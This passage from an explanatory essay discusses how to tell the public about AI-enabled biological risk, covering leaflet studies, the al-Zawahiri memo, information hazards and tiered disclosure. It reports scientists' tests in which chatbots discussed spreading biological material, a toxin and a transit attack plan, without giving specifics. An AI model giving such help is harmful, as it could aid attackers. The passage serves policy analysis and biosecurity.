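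The researchers wrote a leaflet that answered these questions and tested it in 2008 with 64 new participants. Six groups received the leaflet partway through the story and two only at the end. The leaflet made official messages more credible and tended to increase people's stated willingness to follow advice. Participants also reported less anxiety. One had imagined "huge, big mushroom clouds" and learned from the leaflet that a dirty bomb is nothing like a nuclear explosion.

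That participant then concluded that the bomb would "just take out a street" and that people elsewhere had nothing to worry about. This belief was less alarming than the first but not quite accurate, because wind can carry contamination further than the blast reaches. A teacher who corrects an exaggerated fear should check what people now believe instead.

The study has limits as a test of advance information. Participants got the leaflet after the imaginary explosion, when they had more reason to read it than a household that gets a booklet before any emergency. The focus groups were also small, and participants may have influenced one another's answers.

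Other studies by the same circle of researchers used larger samples or different threats. Pearce, Rubin and colleagues (2012) used a scenario with a hidden radioactive source to examine beliefs and information needs in Britain and Germany. In *Assessing Perceptions AbouT Hazardous Substances (PATHS)*, Rubin, Amlôt and colleagues (2013) developed a questionnaire on how people perceive eight properties of a hazardous substance. They tested it with 2,030 people and four kinds of substance, then used it with 760 people to study the effects of information. An organiser could borrow this approach because it measures what people believe about a substance as well as how worried they are.

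The best evidence on whether safety advice alarms the public concerns gun attacks. British police released a film and leaflet in 2015 advising people to "Run, Hide, Tell", but Denmark held back from issuing similar advice because officials feared scaring the public. CREST's *Communicating effectively with the public about terrorism in crowded places*, from a British centre for security research, reports three survey experiments in which the guidance did not make people think the risk was higher. It did increase their trust, because they thought the security services were better prepared. In one such experiment, 3,003 people in Britain and Denmark were randomly given a leaflet, a film or nothing, and the advice also discouraged some dangerous responses.

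There is therefore little evidence that advance information causes alarm, at least when it gives people something to do. But people already know what a gunman is, and a first explanation of an unfamiliar danger, such as an engineered virus, could well raise more concern than advice about a familiar one.

### Intentions and conduct

In all these studies, people reported what they would do, but in an emergency they might be separated from their children, unable to get a phone signal or surrounded by others who are running. After the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, people kept seeking medical attention for days, according to *The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism*. During the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, about 5% of Americans obtained antibiotics against public health instructions. Both cases show how much people's behavior can differ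 from official advice, though not how people would have behaved if they had been well informed.

There is little evidence from real events. The UK government's *Effective strategies for communicating with the public*, a review of research published from 2011 to April 2024, found only 12 studies, nine of them about the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. Most were descriptive, and the reviewers could draw few conclusions about what works. In one study, 969 people who attended seminars on radiation and health were less concerned immediately afterwards. The review does not mention any check on whether their beliefs were more accurate, or any comparison with people who had not attended.

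Another review, *Mass Casualty Decontamination Guidance and Psychosocial Aspects of CBRN Incident Management*, suggests that people may learn what to do more reliably from emergency exercises than from a leaflet. A government could hardly run exercises for 25 million households, but it could run them for people likely to be in charge of others, such as teachers and station staff.

### A warning that offers nothing to do

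The advice "Go In, Stay In, Tune In" can help someone who knows nothing about chemistry, but the warning "AI may be making biological weapons easier to build" doesn't tell that person what to do. The academic interviewed by Times Higher Education made this complaint about the 2004 booklet, saying that without knowing the emergency "it is difficult to know what to do". The complaint applies more strongly to AI, which is one possible contributor to an attack rather than an emergency in itself.

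AI makes almost no difference to how households should respond to an epidemic. If a dangerous disease spreads, people should follow public health advice whether the organism came from a bat, a laboratory accident or someone who used a chatbot to help make it. Household advice about AI-enabled pathogens would therefore be the same as ordinary epidemic advice but sound more frightening, and health agencies can give the ordinary advice without mentioning AI.

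People have more use for the warning in other roles. A voter can ask a candidate about checks on DNA orders. An employee of a laboratory supply company can learn which purchases to report, and a university can decide who may use its equipment. A parent can learn that a teenager's questions to a chatbot about viruses are most likely for homework, but can do very little else.

Campaign organizers should therefore decide which of these people they are addressing before buying advertisements. An honest message to the general public would be that AI may be increasing a risk that is still hard to measure, that households need no special preparations for it, and that the main decisions belong to governments and companies. This is less memorable than advice to buy duct tape, but people who aren't told that they need no special preparations may look for something to buy.

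### The memo in Kabul

A public warning can also reach the people it warns about. After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from an al-Qaeda office. They contained a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, to its military chief. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons and wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they could be made simply, from easily available materials.

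The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests one possible source of that concern. In November 1997 William Cohen, the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of this appearance allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

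The memo is good evidence that warnings can attract interest, but it doesn't prove that al-Qaeda would have ignored these weapons otherwise. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to the Tokyo subway attack, which was reported worldwide. The Combating Terrorism Center article also describes a weapons of mass destruction committee within a structure that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s. Al-Zawahiri may have been giving a colleague a simplified explanation for a decision with several causes.

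Developing a capability proved harder for al-Qaeda than becoming interested in one. After the memo, the group started a programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri dismissed its first scientist, who had failed to get what the group wanted. The second had to abandon the laboratory when the US-led coalition intervened in Afghanistan in 2001.

According to the memo, the warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention by claiming that the weapons were easy to make. That claim was the least accurate part of the warnings. An accurate account would have stressed how often such projects fail, which voters needed to hear and an attacker would have found least encouraging. Accuracy served security in this case, though it doesn't always. A speaker who tells an audience that anyone with a chatbot can now build a weapon is repeating Cohen's mistake.

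### Information hazards

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that managing information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, takes more than choosing a point between openness and secrecy. The hazard depends partly on who might use the information, and both openness and secrecy can backfire.

Publishing something easy to discover does little damage if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, because they probably know it or soon will. But if there are many unskilled attackers, the same fact could get some of them past an obstacle they would never have overcome otherwise. Information also matters more when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a project, and less when many others are still missing.

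This reasoning is useful for deciding how to report the laboratory trials of AI. The share of beginners who finish a task is very informative for voters and almost useless to an attacker. Reporting the exact point at which a model helped people who would otherwise have failed is riskier, because an attacker could learn from it where to ask for help. Unfortunately, this is also the detail that a curious legislator is most likely to request.

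Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013 in which secrecy helped to prolong a mistaken alarm. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. This limited how many other laboratories could check the claim or work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins.

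In 2001, Australian scientists published work on an altered mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised the worry that someone might do the same with smallpox. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, while others thought it had usefully shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Lewis and colleagues think the case for publishing had to meet a higher standard than in the toxin case, because the worst outcome was so much graver.

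They recommend thinking about hazards before the research starts, estimating how much the information would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Thinking early matters because a public dispute over whether to suppress a paper draws attention to it.

One protection they suggest is for scientists to write in jargon that professionals understand easily and others don't, though they warn that this might not last. Jargon now offers less protection because a chatbot can translate a technical paper into plain language in seconds. Anyone preparing a course should assume that if a specialist could extract something dangerous from the material, a determined amateur with a good model could extract at least part of it.

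### What Kevin Esvelt shared and withheld

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations from scientists, including Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt shared conversations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that covered ways of spreading biological material, threats to livestock and a new toxin, but he judged others too dangerous to share.

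(Esvelt had also helped prepare the test tubes that Casagrande took to the White House in 2023. The Times names ChatGPT as the chatbot involved, while Bloomberg's account named Claude.)

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a model for an AI company, told the Times how the chatbot had planned an attack on a transit system, but asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics. A confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the company. Relman said the company added some safeguards after the test, but he thought them insufficient. Omitting the pathogen protects the public, but keeping the company anonymous mainly protects the company, because readers can't tell which product worried Relman.

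Esvelt and others worried that news articles could guide attackers, but hoped that publicity would push companies to improve their safeguards. There is some sign that pressure works, since Google told the Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. But the Times found that an older Claude model would discuss a crop disease that the newer one would not, so a fix to one model can leave the information available from another.

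The companies said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and one thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Consulting these experts was better than publishing Esvelt's opinion alone, and better than what most demonstrations for lawmakers have done. But readers could not judge the conversations for themselves, because the published fragments were too short and the rest was withheld. They had to decide whom to trust, knowing that Esvelt has warned about these dangers for years and that the companies sell the products.

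### The case against secrecy

The Washington Institute's *Enhancing Public Preparedness* argues for openness on democratic grounds. If a threat justifies spending public money on preparation, the government owes the public an explanation of it before an attack. Voters and most legislators can't tell whether an AI law is too strict or too weak if the evidence for it is secret. The House members who watched models without safeguards behind closed doors formed strong impressions that nobody else could check.

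Secrecy also makes exaggeration easier. When Anthropic reported in September 2026 on the suspicious biological research it had blocked, it withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It did so partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims, and naming an innocent researcher would have been a serious wrong.

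But Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That conclusion is much firmer than Anthropic's. Weber may have had good reasons for it, but the public has no way to find out, and readers could easily remember his statement and forget the company's doubt.

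People who favour secrecy can fairly answer that voters can judge a policy without technical instructions. Voters do need to know how large an effect was, what the researchers compared it with, who did the testing and who disagrees, but almost none of that helps an attacker. The democratic argument for disclosure is therefore much stronger against withholding whole findings than against withholding technical steps. The hard cases are those where the technical step is itself the evidence. The public then needs someone independent who has seen the step and is allowed to report whether the summary is fair.

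### One claim at three levels

Governments divide material by audience partly to make it more useful. In one edition of the UK's public risk register, the Cabinet Office asks everyone to read the chapter on risks, then directs organisations to one chapter of advice and households to another. Neither advice chapter contains anything secret; they are separate because organisations and households have different things to do.

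The other reason to divide the audience is that some information is hazardous. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an online post about risky information in biology, point out that the risk of sharing an idea can vary greatly with the audience. Sometimes telling one key researcher brings nearly all the benefit.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, sets out a procedure for deciding what research to disclose. Researchers score the likelihood and the impact of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into advice. In the paper's worked example, a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 mean that the team can publish its results but not its methods or sensitive data. The paper acknowledges that such grids can put chances of 0.01% and 1% in the same box, although the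 second implies a hundred times the expected harm, so rare catastrophes need separate thought.

The table applies the idea to an invented finding from a government test of whether an unnamed model helps beginners with a harmless practice task.

| Audience | How the finding could read |
|---|---|
| The public | In a November 2026 test, 60 of 200 beginners with the model finished a harmless practice task, compared with 36 of 200 who had only a search engine. The testers supplied all the materials. The result does not show that any of them could make a weapon. |
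| Legislators, their staff and civil servants | The public version, plus: The gain was 12 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 20). The model ran without safeguards. An open-weight model gave about half the gain. Two of the five outside reviewers thought the task easier than the real work. |
| Specialists with security clearances | The officials' version, plus the name of the task, the model's answers, the points where people failed without it, and the reviewers' reasons for thinking the result does or doesn't apply to particular weapons. |

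The levels can differ in detail, but they should all give the same overall impression. If an aide with a clearance reads the full file and finds that the public version was misleading, the public version has failed, even if it was carefully worded. By that standard, the public version in the example should be corrected to include the reviewers' doubt about the task, because that doubt could change how worried a person should be and mentioning it reveals nothing sensitive.

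The 2024 DHS proposals for common classification guidance and vetted training would have helped with the most restricted level. The middle level is harder to protect. A member of RAND's expert panel observed that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if only people who need it are supposed to see it. Legislative offices forward documents, and staff change jobs. Whoever writes the officials' version should assume it will eventually appear in a newspaper, and should leave out anything that would do harm if published.

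The lines between levels also need dates. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more or less hazardous as technology changes. A detail that was harmless when only a few laboratories could use it may become dangerous when equipment gets cheaper. Another that officials guarded in 2026 may be in textbooks by 2030, and keeping it secret after that would hide it only from people who rely on official briefings.
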